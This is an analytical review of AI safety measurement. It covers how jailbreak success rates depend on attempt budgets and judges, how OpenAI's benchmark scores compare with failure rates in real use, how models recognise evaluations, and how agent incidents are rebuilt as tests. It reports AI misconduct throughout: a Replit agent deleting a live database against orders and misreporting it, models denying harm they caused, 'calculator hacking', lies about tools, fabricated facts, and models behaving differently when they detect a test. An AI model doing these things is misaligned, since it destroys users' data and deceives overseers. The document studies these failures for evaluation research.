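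Other test builders have tried to address the handicap by controlling which models they compare. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) acknowledges that a model used to create its attacks could be at an unfair disadvantage, and the next version will exclude such models from testing. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) selects attacks using several development models and then tests different models. That removes the direct handicap, but models related to the development models could still be at a disadvantage if they share the same weaknesses.

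### When attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what the attackers want, what resources they have and what counts as success. Two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and the tests measure both accurately. They liken an invalid comparison to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, a flaw that a larger trial would not fix.

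The number of attempts is the easiest of these conditions to overlook. Many tests count an attack goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

In a hypothetical example with three assistants, an attack has a 2% chance of working on assistant A and a 10% chance on assistant B, whatever the attacker's goal. Attacks on assistant C always work for one-fifth of the goals and never for the rest.

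| Attempts per goal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 41% | 20% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 99.5% | 20% |

A is safer than B at any equal budget, but if A's developer allows 50 attempts and B's developer allows five, the published rates are 64% and 41%, and B looks safer. Even when budgets are equal, the ranking can depend on their size. A is the safest of the three if the attacker gets one attempt, but C overtakes A at the twelfth attempt and is the safest at 50. The right budget depends on the threat. Someone who plants instructions on a page that an agent reads once has few chances, while someone with an account and a script has many.

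Chouldechova and colleagues found this fault in one published comparison. A paper had reported that its new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of goals and an established method on 31%, but the new method had 392 responses per goal to choose from and the established method had one. A method with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time. In their own experiment on a small Llama 2 model, they achieved 83% of the goals by simply asking each question 50 times. The best elaborate jailbreak in an earlier study had achieved 88% on that model, with a slightly different judge.

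Later experiments show how much an attack's budget can affect rankings. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two attack methods on the open model Vicuna. When the first method could draw up to 25 responses per request and the second only one, the first led by 32 percentage points. When both were limited to five, the first trailed by 50 points. That change also reduced the first method from five parallel searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal. *MT-JailBench* (2026) reports that three of the multi-turn attacks it tested lost much of their success under a tighter budget, while two others were fairly stable.

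Even a single contest can produce very different attack success rates. In the second Gray Swan contest, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of attempts, but they beat it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. A developer can make the model look nearly invulnerable or quite weak by choosing which figure to report.

Prompt sets can differ as much as budgets. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found that many were harmless, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activity. A model that answers the other nine gets a bad score for behaviour that may be acceptable.

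Judges can also create a difference where none exists. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it counts as successes) × (1 − α)

In an example from the same paper, attacks on two systems actually succeed half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of the responses from each correctly. On the first system, it correctly counts 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it counts 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, so the measured rate is 60%. The remedy is to measure the judge's errors separately for each system. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, one family of attacks that relied on translation had a 96% success rate when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a language model assessed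 the answers. In many of the apparent successes on Vicuna, the model had only translated the request back into English.

Two tests of Astra's resistance to hidden instructions show that the measured size of an improvement can depend on the test. In OpenAI's internal test, which uses GPT-Red, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, an eighteenfold drop in failures. On 1,810 saved attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 contests, the estimated success rate over 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, about a threefold drop. The number of attempts doesn't fully explain the difference between these results. If every internal attack had the same chance of success, the drop over 15 attempts would still be about fourteenfold. Astra's training against GPT-Red probably explains part of the difference, though the scenarios also differed. Astra was more robust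 in both tests, but the eighteenfold figure applies only to attacks from GPT-Red.

None of this is an argument against using red-teaming to find faults, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt exercises meant only to show that a failure is possible.

### Checking that old holes stay closed

Fixed sets of old attacks are well suited to regression testing. The selection problem matters much less here because the test only checks whether these particular attacks work. If an old jailbreak starts working again, the developer knows that a fix has failed and has an example to investigate.

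Each attack still needs several runs. If an attack worked half the time before the repair, the unrepaired model would pass a single run half the time, but five in a row only about 3% of the time.

A regression set can include attacks that developers have trained on, as long as nobody presents the score as evidence of resistance to new attacks. Gray Swan's organisers gave participating companies the full attack data on their own models to help make them more robust. They publicly released only 95 attacks on Qwen, all of which had failed on every closed model. Keeping the rest private makes it harder for developers to train on the whole benchmark and for criminals to copy the attacks.

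Private attacks go out of date too. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which adaptive attackers broke defences with a reported attack success rate of zero, and planned to repeat their contest with new scenarios and models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

Unlike its static evaluation, OpenAI's regression tests for Astra included the product's other safeguards. The company found no material regressions, and neither the old cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations of them produced a successful attack on ExploitBench. OpenAI also searched for new jailbreak methods, using attackers that could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. One part of this red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. The search found additional jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attack code, and OpenAI had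 to add protections against them.

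## Deployed models: test scores compared with failure rates in use

Most people who use a chatbot never try to jailbreak it, so attack success rates are poor evidence of how often an ordinary user gets a harmful answer. To find out how much a selection rule changes a score, evaluators need to measure the same kind of failure in the same model twice, once on selected items and once on a representative sample of real use. OpenAI has published such pairs of figures since March 2026.

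### One model, two failure rates

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it tested the model on its Production Benchmarks, also called Challenging Prompts. This set of real conversations, chosen by observed failure, had replaced the nearly saturated Standard set. GPT-5.5 gave unsafe output on 17.8% of the harassment items. For the same system card, OpenAI also had the model answer a broadly representative sample of recent conversations, and estimated that about 0.056% of its turns, or one in 1,800, might violate the harassment policy. The benchmark rate is about 318 times this estimate.

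A harassment failure rate of 17.8% on the benchmark and 0.056% overall can both be right. The rates would be consistent if conversations like those in the benchmark made up one turn in 318 and the model never produced harassment anywhere else. Some failures presumably happen in other conversations too, so conversations like the benchmark's are probably even rarer than that.

The smaller figure is less reliable. It covers the model alone, so OpenAI's other safeguards should make the rate in the finished product lower. OpenAI also called the method experimental and warned of "significant biases" in some of the estimates. Nobody has been able to check this figure properly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had changed its methods so much by July that a fair comparison with GPT-5.5's real failure rates was no longer feasible. Under the new methods, it forecast 8.6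 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the earlier estimate for GPT-5.5. Yet the two models did not differ significantly on harassment, so most of that drop probably came from the change in methods, which might have put GPT-5.5's gap closer to 2,000-fold.

The previous model provides firmer evidence, because its failures in real use have been counted. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study that OpenAI published in June 2026, give both figures for GPT-5.4:

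| Category | Unsafe on Challenging Prompts | Unsafe in real use, per 100,000 turns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
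| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | – |

For harassment, the gap is again a little over 300-fold. But the ratio varies twentyfold between categories, so dividing a benchmark score by a standard factor won't give the real failure rate. The categories also rank differently. Sexual content was the most common failure in use, well ahead of harassment, but a distant third on the benchmark. In two categories, the benchmark found no failures even though users were encountering them.

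The benchmark scores also have faults. In the April system card, GPT-5.5 failed 13.2% of the hate items, more than twice GPT-5.4's share. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations. By July the company had merged hate and harassment into one test, on which GPT-5.5 scored 100%, even though it had failed more than a sixth of the harassment items in April. The scores listed for the three earlier models hadn't changed. OpenAI had probably not rerun them, and if so, the new row compares models on different versions of the test. Choosing items by observed failure tends to pick up grading errors like the one over translations.

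### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues wanted to forecast failure rates before a release. Their method, deployment simulation, works like this:

1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
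4. A grader, the language model GPT-5 Thinking, counts the failures of each known kind. The share of replies with a failure is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader counts the same failures in real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The results don't cover business customers, coding agents or conversations with attached files, which the researchers left out. They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern content that OpenAI restricts, and the other nine mostly concern deception, such as inventing the results of a web search or claiming to have finished a task.

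The study uses the same grader before and after release, so it tests whether the forecast matches the grader's later count. Any harm the grader overlooks would be missing from both figures. To detect deceptive behaviour, the grader also relies on the model's written reasoning, which would no longer help if future models hid their intentions.

The researchers tested their forecasts for GPT-5.4 against two simpler ones. The first assumes that each failure will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The second uses the Challenging Prompts, which cover only nine of the 20 categories. For each category, the researchers fitted a line to the three earlier models,

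log(real failure rate) = α × log(failure rate on Challenging Prompts) + β

and read off the real rate that GPT-5.4's test score implied. To keep the logarithms finite where a test had found no failures, they added half a failure to each count and one to the number of items.

### The preregistration and its amendments

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the two-week measurement period began on 12 March. On 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use, they registered new forecasts from a more realistic version of the simulation. They first looked at the real outcomes the next day, so they made all the final forecasts without knowing the outcomes, although they made some of them after release.

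After seeing the outcomes, they found two mistakes, both of which had made the simulation look better by comparison. A programming error had made the forecasts from the Challenging Prompts worse than they should have been. They had also miscopied GPT-5.2's failure rate for "fabricated facts", meaning statements that the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. The rate was 267.7 per 100,000 instead of 74. The table shows the p-value at each stage, which is roughly the chance of seeing such a large advantage for the simulation if it were no better.

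| Stage | Against the previous model's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The last figure is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, but Williams and colleagues caution against treating it as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The corrections show how much a single mistyped number can matter in a study with only 20 categories.

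All the researchers worked at OpenAI. They tested their own method using the company's private data and one of its models as the grader. Outsiders can't repeat the main experiment.

### Did failures become more or less common?

A developer about to release a model may care less about exact rates than about which failures will become more common. Three updates (from GPT-5 to 5.1, then to 5.2, then to 5.4) and nine categories give 27 changes to predict. The simulation got the direction right for 20 of them, and the Challenging Prompts for 16. Among the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right 12 times and the Challenging Prompts seven times, which is close to chance.

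Part of this difference comes from extremism. None of the models failed any of the extremism items in the Challenging Prompts, so that test predicted no change in extremism for any of the three updates, and the study counted all three predictions as errors. All three real changes were large, and the simulation predicted them correctly. Without extremism, the simulation predicted nine of the ten large changes correctly, and the Challenging Prompts predicted seven. For changes of every size, the scores were 17 and 16 out of 24. It is fair to mark a test down when it can't detect a change, but extremism is so rare that GPT-5.1's real rate of 2.0 per 100,000 corresponds to about four replies in the sample. The simulation did better in these data, but its advantage is based on few cases.

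Help with violent wrongdoing is the clearest example of a test that misled:

| Update | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Simulated failures per 100,000 | Real failures per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% → 4.1% | 26.1 → 14.3 | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 4.1% → 2.1% | 14.8 → 6.2 | 19.7 → 24.9 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 2.1% → 2.9% | 26.2 → 15.9 | 24.9 → 15.9 |

In the first update, the failure rate on the test more than doubled, while the failure rate in use fell by 44%. A safety team that relied on the test would have worried about an update that made this failure less common.

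The formula for mixtures shows how the failure rate can rise on the test while falling in use. Suppose that requests like those in the test make up one turn in 10,000, or ten in every 100,000. Those ten turns contribute about 0.2 failures at a failure rate of 1.8%, and about 0.4 at 4.1%. All the other failures per 100,000 turns, 35.0 before the update and 19.3 after it, would come from requests unlike those in the test. GPT-5.1 could easily have become worse at requests like those in the test and much better at the rest. Chance may also explain part of the rise on the test, since a few extra failures can move a score from 1.8% to 4.1% unless the test set is large. A change in what users asked is a less likely explanation for the fall in use, because the rate also fell in the simulation, which used the older model's conversations.

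In this category, the test failure rate moved in the opposite direction from the failure rate in use at every update. A line fitted to the first three models therefore slopes downwards, with α at about −0.6, and predicts fewer failures in use when a model fails more test items. For GPT-5.4, the line predicted 23.7 failures per 100,000, while the simulation predicted 15.9, which matched the actual rate. In the category of non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 failed none of the test items, and the fitted line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

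These lines had only three points each, so they would have been unreliable even for a much better test. OpenAI warns against reading Challenging Prompts scores as estimates of real rates. But people compare the scores of successive models to see whether safety is improving, and the scores in the table are a poor guide to that narrower question.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI reports that the simulation's typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 across all the releases in the study. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, the forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Reading a benchmark score as a failure rate would give a much less accurate estimate.

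The previous model's rates were a much tougher rival. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, which is why the p-value was 0.66. The scoring rule was

loss = −[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast, N the number of replies checked and K the number with the failure. The loss is small when the forecast makes the observed count unsurprising. Errors on common failures weigh most, so a few categories decided the result. Fabricated facts occurred 322 times per 100,000 turns. The simulation had forecast 127, while simply repeating GPT-5.2's rate would have given 268. If the researchers had left out that category, the average would have favoured the simulation. On the other side, the simulation did very well on lies about tools, forecasting 198 per 100,000 when the real rate was 207 and GPT-5.2's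 had been 65.

Many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a forecast of no change was hard to beat. The simulation came closer to the actual rate than that forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues emphasise the first group of 11 because a developer most needs warning of large changes, but nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

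Failure rates in real use also change while the model stays the same. The median change during one model's time in service was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Updates to OpenAI's standing instructions to its models may explain some of this variation. The researchers concluded that they should probably have replayed only the most recent conversations instead of sampling from the whole period.

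### Later releases

Since the study, selected tests and estimates from real use have continued to give different results. On the Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 29.2% of the gore items, up from 20.0% for GPT-5.5, and the two models did about equally well on sexual content. In the simulation, the rate of gore did not change significantly, while disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. OpenAI used a lenient significance level of 10% and did not correct for the number of categories, so it could expect about one false alarm in ten comparisons.

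Test scores and failure rates in use disagreed more sharply after an update in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a test in which a simulated user has long, difficult conversations about self-harm with the model. The new version of Sol gave unsafe replies 9.9% of the time, three times as often as the version it replaced. But when OpenAI tried the new version with real users, it saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm. It released the model and promised to investigate the disparity. The trial with real users is reassuring only if it was large. In the 2026 study, unsafe replies about self-harm occurred about four times per 100,000 turns. At that rate, OpenAI would have to grade around 200,000 replies from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a threefold increase.

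Whether test scores or failure rates in use matter more depends partly on the harm. In *GPT-5.6*, a commentary on the July system card, thezvi welcomes the move towards estimates from real traffic, arguing that it matters little if someone can coax hateful statements out of a model as long as they are rare in practice. That argument is reasonable for hateful statements but weaker for self-harm, where one bad conversation with a vulnerable person can do irreversible damage. A test full of difficult self-harm cases is worth having even if its scores are a poor forecast of failures in use. thezvi also questions OpenAI's test of factual errors, which uses conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a mistake. If those included GPT-5.5's mistakes, the test would favour its successor.

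### A failure that nobody had listed

GPT-5.1 introduced a new kind of misbehaviour, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. No threat model had included this, and a test set built from earlier models' failures would also have missed it, because those models hadn't done it.

Williams and colleagues later replayed GPT-5-era conversations with GPT-5.1, and their automated audit found the problem. OpenAI could therefore have discovered it before the release by running the audit then. This is the study's best evidence for testing on ordinary conversations, because the requests that triggered the behaviour didn't look risky and nobody had a reason to select them. But it is only one case, the failure was fairly common, and the researchers call it limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

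The prediction for GPT-5.4 was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of turns, and the audit of real conversations found none. This result depends on the assumption that the audit notices any behaviour that appears at least ten times. A failure with a rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, so it would rarely be missing from the sample by chance, but an audit that doesn't recognise the behaviour could miss every case.

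The simulation's worst forecast was also for calculator hacking. It predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a steep fall when the rate roughly tripled.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the failure rates seen in real use, but this one didn't. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, and much less came from a change in what users asked. With a perfectly simulated environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the version used in ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. In July, OpenAI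 reported no calculator hacking in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging if the fix worked, but the older simulation also showed very little calculator hacking just before it became more common.

Even a perfect simulation can find only the failures in its sample. OpenAI's limit of about one failure in 200,000 messages matches the size of most of the study's samples. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one failure on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Weighted sampling could lower the limit, but the study didn't include it.

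### Models that recognise a test

Selected items have another weakness if a model can tell they are a test, because it may then behave better than in real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the replayed ones as evaluations. It gave the same label to between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each of six groups of conventional tests, which included coding problems, mathematics questions and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception.

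Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified as tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works, so the researchers also searched the model's reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment. Such remarks appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and 26.8% of the deception scenarios. Almost all of those in the deception scenarios came from a single test, which gives the model a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. The share was 4% or less in most of the other scenarios and zero in the coding and mathematics tests.

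The comparison didn't include the Challenging Prompts. They come from real conversations, so they probably give fewer clues that they are tests than invented scenarios do. Test recognition is therefore unlikely to explain why they forecast so badly. It is a greater problem for items that experts write from a threat model.

Agents are harder to replay convincingly, since a coding agent may run hundreds of commands on files and services that have changed since the original task. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. When this simulator had only the basic set-up, a judge comparing a real and a simulated piece of work mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original transcript, a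 copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

There is some evidence that such simulations predict real behaviour. The simulation of coding work inside OpenAI showed more severe misbehaviour with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the new model.

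Newer models more often show awareness that they may be in an evaluation. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which came from several models. To check whether this could explain Astra's better behaviour, OpenAI compared the two models on tasks where neither one's reasoning showed any awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer severe cases than Sol, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on awareness of the evaluation. However, this check can't detect awareness that is missing from the written reasoning. Awareness is more common in scenarios invented for a test. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found it in 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on how much reasoning the model did. Apollo concluded that the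 low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Only the developer has recent private conversations to replay. Outsiders can use WildChat, the public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that users agreed to share in exchange for free access. Williams and colleagues had three newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. On average, the resulting estimates differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent data. The safer of two models had the lower estimate 64% of the time, which is a respectable result for conversations that were two or three years old.

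*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1's replies at a rate similar to that in actual use, although the old conversations contained no examples of it. An outside evaluator could therefore have found the problem without OpenAI's data. However, the errors varied widely, and covering 95% of the estimates required a margin of about elevenfold in either direction. In the six categories most closely connected with agents' work, such as false claims about tools or finished tasks, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. Two-thirds of the WildChat conversations in the sample contain no more than two user messages, and hardly any resemble a long task with tools.

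Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When the grader couldn't see it, the average error on deceptive and similar behaviour rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as a fact.

Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to bring out serious misbehaviour. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Ordinary conversations and scenarios built around expected dangers can therefore produce almost the same ranking, despite containing very different situations. One explanation is that models that behave well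 in everyday chats also resist serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest another, that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as invented facts or poorly judged refusals, and provides little information about the rare dangers it was designed to find.

They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

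## Incident records and rebuilt incidents

Outsiders who can't replay a company's private conversations can still build a test from a public report of a failure that did visible harm. Such a test item is chosen by observed failure, but only failures that somebody noticed and made public can be used this way.

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit, a company that hosts software projects online, deleted the live database of a customer, the business-software community SaaStr. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody should change the software, and the user had told it many times to change nothing without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the incident. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt this incident and 95 others as tests, using a system they call ROGUE-AI.

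### From a report to a test item

ROGUE-AI uses AI agents for most of its work. Some search the web for reports, and another compares each report with the most detailed source it can open, such as the company's own account. Of 253 reports, 168 were correct as recorded and 76 needed a correction, often to a number, a date or the name of a model. Seven remained unconfirmed, and two conflicted with their sources. One of those two had a headline saying that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and found that the cause was human error.

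The next agent writes down what the report claims about the cause. For Replit, the task was to fix a bug in a demonstration app, and the hazard was a set of automatic software checks that used the same database as the live site. An agent that ran the checks would destroy live records. Wang and colleagues treat this as a claim about cause and effect, which they measure for each model as

effect of the hazard = Pr(harm with the hazard) − Pr(harm without the hazard)

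The cause that a writer assigns to the incident determines what the item tests. Someone who blamed the agent's disregard for the code freeze would write an item in which the agent must knowingly break a rule to destroy the records. In the ROGUE-AI version, an agent can destroy them by taking a routine step and overlooking its side effect.

A builder agent then creates the environment, a sealed-off copy of a software project. The user complains that the search for executives is broken. A file in the project explains that the test version and the live version share a database, and running the checks wipes 1,206 live records. The builder also makes a matched control, a second copy in which the checks use a temporary database but nothing else changes. The builder fills in details missing from the report with neutral defaults, and may not add any rule, pressure or hint that the report lacks.

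Before the real test, a reckless script must cause the harm in the incident version but not in the control, and a careful script must cause no harm in either. A model from a different company checks that an agent doing the job normally would come across the hazard.

The grading rule is a short program that checks the database after each session. It does not use the agent's own account, because the Replit agent had misreported its actions. That precaution seems wise, because across all the rebuilt incidents, Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

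Wang and colleagues report that current models wiped the live records in about half of the Replit sessions, while all 15 control sessions kept them. A shared database is enough to produce this harm. It is less certain that a shared database explains what happened in July 2025, because the researchers couldn't see Replit's logs and ran different models. The detailed results also vary a good deal. GPT-5.6 Luna deleted nothing in 66 sessions with the code freeze, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked for permission when run in their makers' own coding products. So the figure of about half may come mostly from weaker models or from another version of the rebuild.

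### Why catalogues can't give failure rates

The contents of an incident catalogue depend partly on how its editors define an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the OECD and the EU's AI Act define incidents by harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also accepts near misses. If a permission setting had stopped the Replit agent just in time, the event would have made an equally good test item, but only a catalogue that accepts near misses could have included it.

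*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events involving AI agents that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and merged reports of the same event. They declare a conflict of interest because their employer sells security products for agents. The table shows how the events came to light and how many harmed a real person or organisation.

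| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that a researcher reported to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

More than half of the records describe things that could go wrong, and almost none of those caused harm. The share of harmful events in the whole catalogue depends mostly on how active security researchers have been.

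The same problem remains when Kumar and colleagues restrict the catalogue to the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. One independent research site was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, none of which involved realised harm, and excluding that site raises the share to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. The share depends heavily on who publishes, and neither 24% nor 40% is the true figure for deployed agents.

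A catalogue also doesn't record the uses in which nothing went wrong. The number of records of a given failure should be roughly

expected records = uses × prevalence × chance that a case becomes public

Suppose one kind of failure occurs once in 1,000 uses, but only one case in 100,000 becomes public, perhaps because it is merely annoying. Another occurs once in 100,000 uses, and one case in 100 becomes public. The second will have ten times as many records, although it is a hundred times rarer. Nobody knows the chance of publication for most failures, so an importance weight can't correct the count.

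Comparisons within a catalogue can mislead for the same reason. Among the 336 records, realised harm appears in 54% of those involving fully autonomous systems and 8% of those involving assistants. This gap is weak evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because 76 of the 83 records about assistants are research demonstrations or vulnerabilities that researchers reported to vendors, and these rarely involve any harm. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue to give both groups the same mix of disclosure routes, the figures were 45% and 42%.

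Catalogues are better at showing what a test leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a prompt injection test that combines 17 user tools with 62 attacker goals to make 1,054 cases. The registry divides agents into twelve "surfaces", such as coding agents, browser agents and consumer chatbots. InjecAgent's cases cover only three of these. Every case also needs an attacker, so the test can't reveal any of the 92 safety failures in the registry that involved no attacker, such as an agent running a destructive command or publishing something without being asked.

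This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats InjecAgent as a general safety test, though it was designed to test attacks. The count of 92 also overstates the gap for language-model agents because it includes failures of physical systems. Only 38 of the 92 are among the 336 records of generative systems that acted themselves.

### The results of 108 rebuilds

Wang and colleagues use "incident" broadly enough to include attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products. After verification, they kept a case only if an action the agent chose had caused the harm and they could reproduce the case without training a model, which left 199. They sorted these into 38 classes by setting and cause, then built 108 replications of 96 incidents, covering every class.

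Each of five current models ran every replication three times in each condition. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of incident sessions, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control sessions. This is the study's strongest result. The controls involve the same work in nearly the same environment, so a general tendency to make mistakes can't explain the harm. In seven replications, however, the control differed from the incident version in more than the hazard, and those extra differences may explain part of the gap in harm rates.

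The paper's headline figure, that ROGUE-AI reproduced 89% of the incidents it rebuilt (96 of 108), combines the main runs with later attempts. In the main runs, the five models caused harm in 57 replications, or 53%. When the researchers returned to the other 51, older or weaker models, including one as small as Llama-3.1-8B, caused the harm in 23 without any change to the build. Another 16 produced the harm in later rounds, in which the researchers could revise a build, for instance by giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail.

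The researchers revised only the replications that had produced no harm, so the share producing harm could only go up. They made the same changes to the controls, which is a good safeguard against creating harm artificially. The 89% is therefore reasonable evidence that most of the reported mechanisms can work in some model, but not that current models repeat 89% of past mistakes.

A replication that produced no harm is also weak evidence. A failure that occurs once in a thousand encounters with a hazard can easily make the news if enough people use the product, but it has a 98.5% chance of not occurring in 15 sessions. For most of the 12 replications that never produced harm, the report described the destructive command but not the conversation that led to it.

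Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2%. A developer could therefore change a score much more by choosing different incidents than by choosing a different model. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in their makers' coding products, each caused harm in three of 30 sessions. All six harmful sessions replicated the same incident, in which an agent copies empty placeholders for files stored online and then deletes the originals.

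Even the same incident can produce different items. Wang and colleagues had another model rebuild 11 incidents from the written records, without seeing the existing versions. The two sets had similar overall harm rates, but only six of the 11 pairs matched on whether the incident would repeat.

### How reporting and rebuilding shape the figures

Of the 199 incidents, 72 did harm in real use, and 62 of those had no attacker, as when an agent deleted the wrong files. Only two of the 72 were prompt injections, compared with 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products. Security researchers seem to have concentrated on a danger that rarely caused the harm people reported.

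The contrast is probably real, but reporting may exaggerate it. Lost data was the most common harm, with 32 of the 72 cases, while data disclosure accounted for ten. People quickly notice that a database has been deleted, but they may never learn that an agent sent their data to a thief. Wang and colleagues also excluded attacks in which a malicious owner told the agent to do harm.

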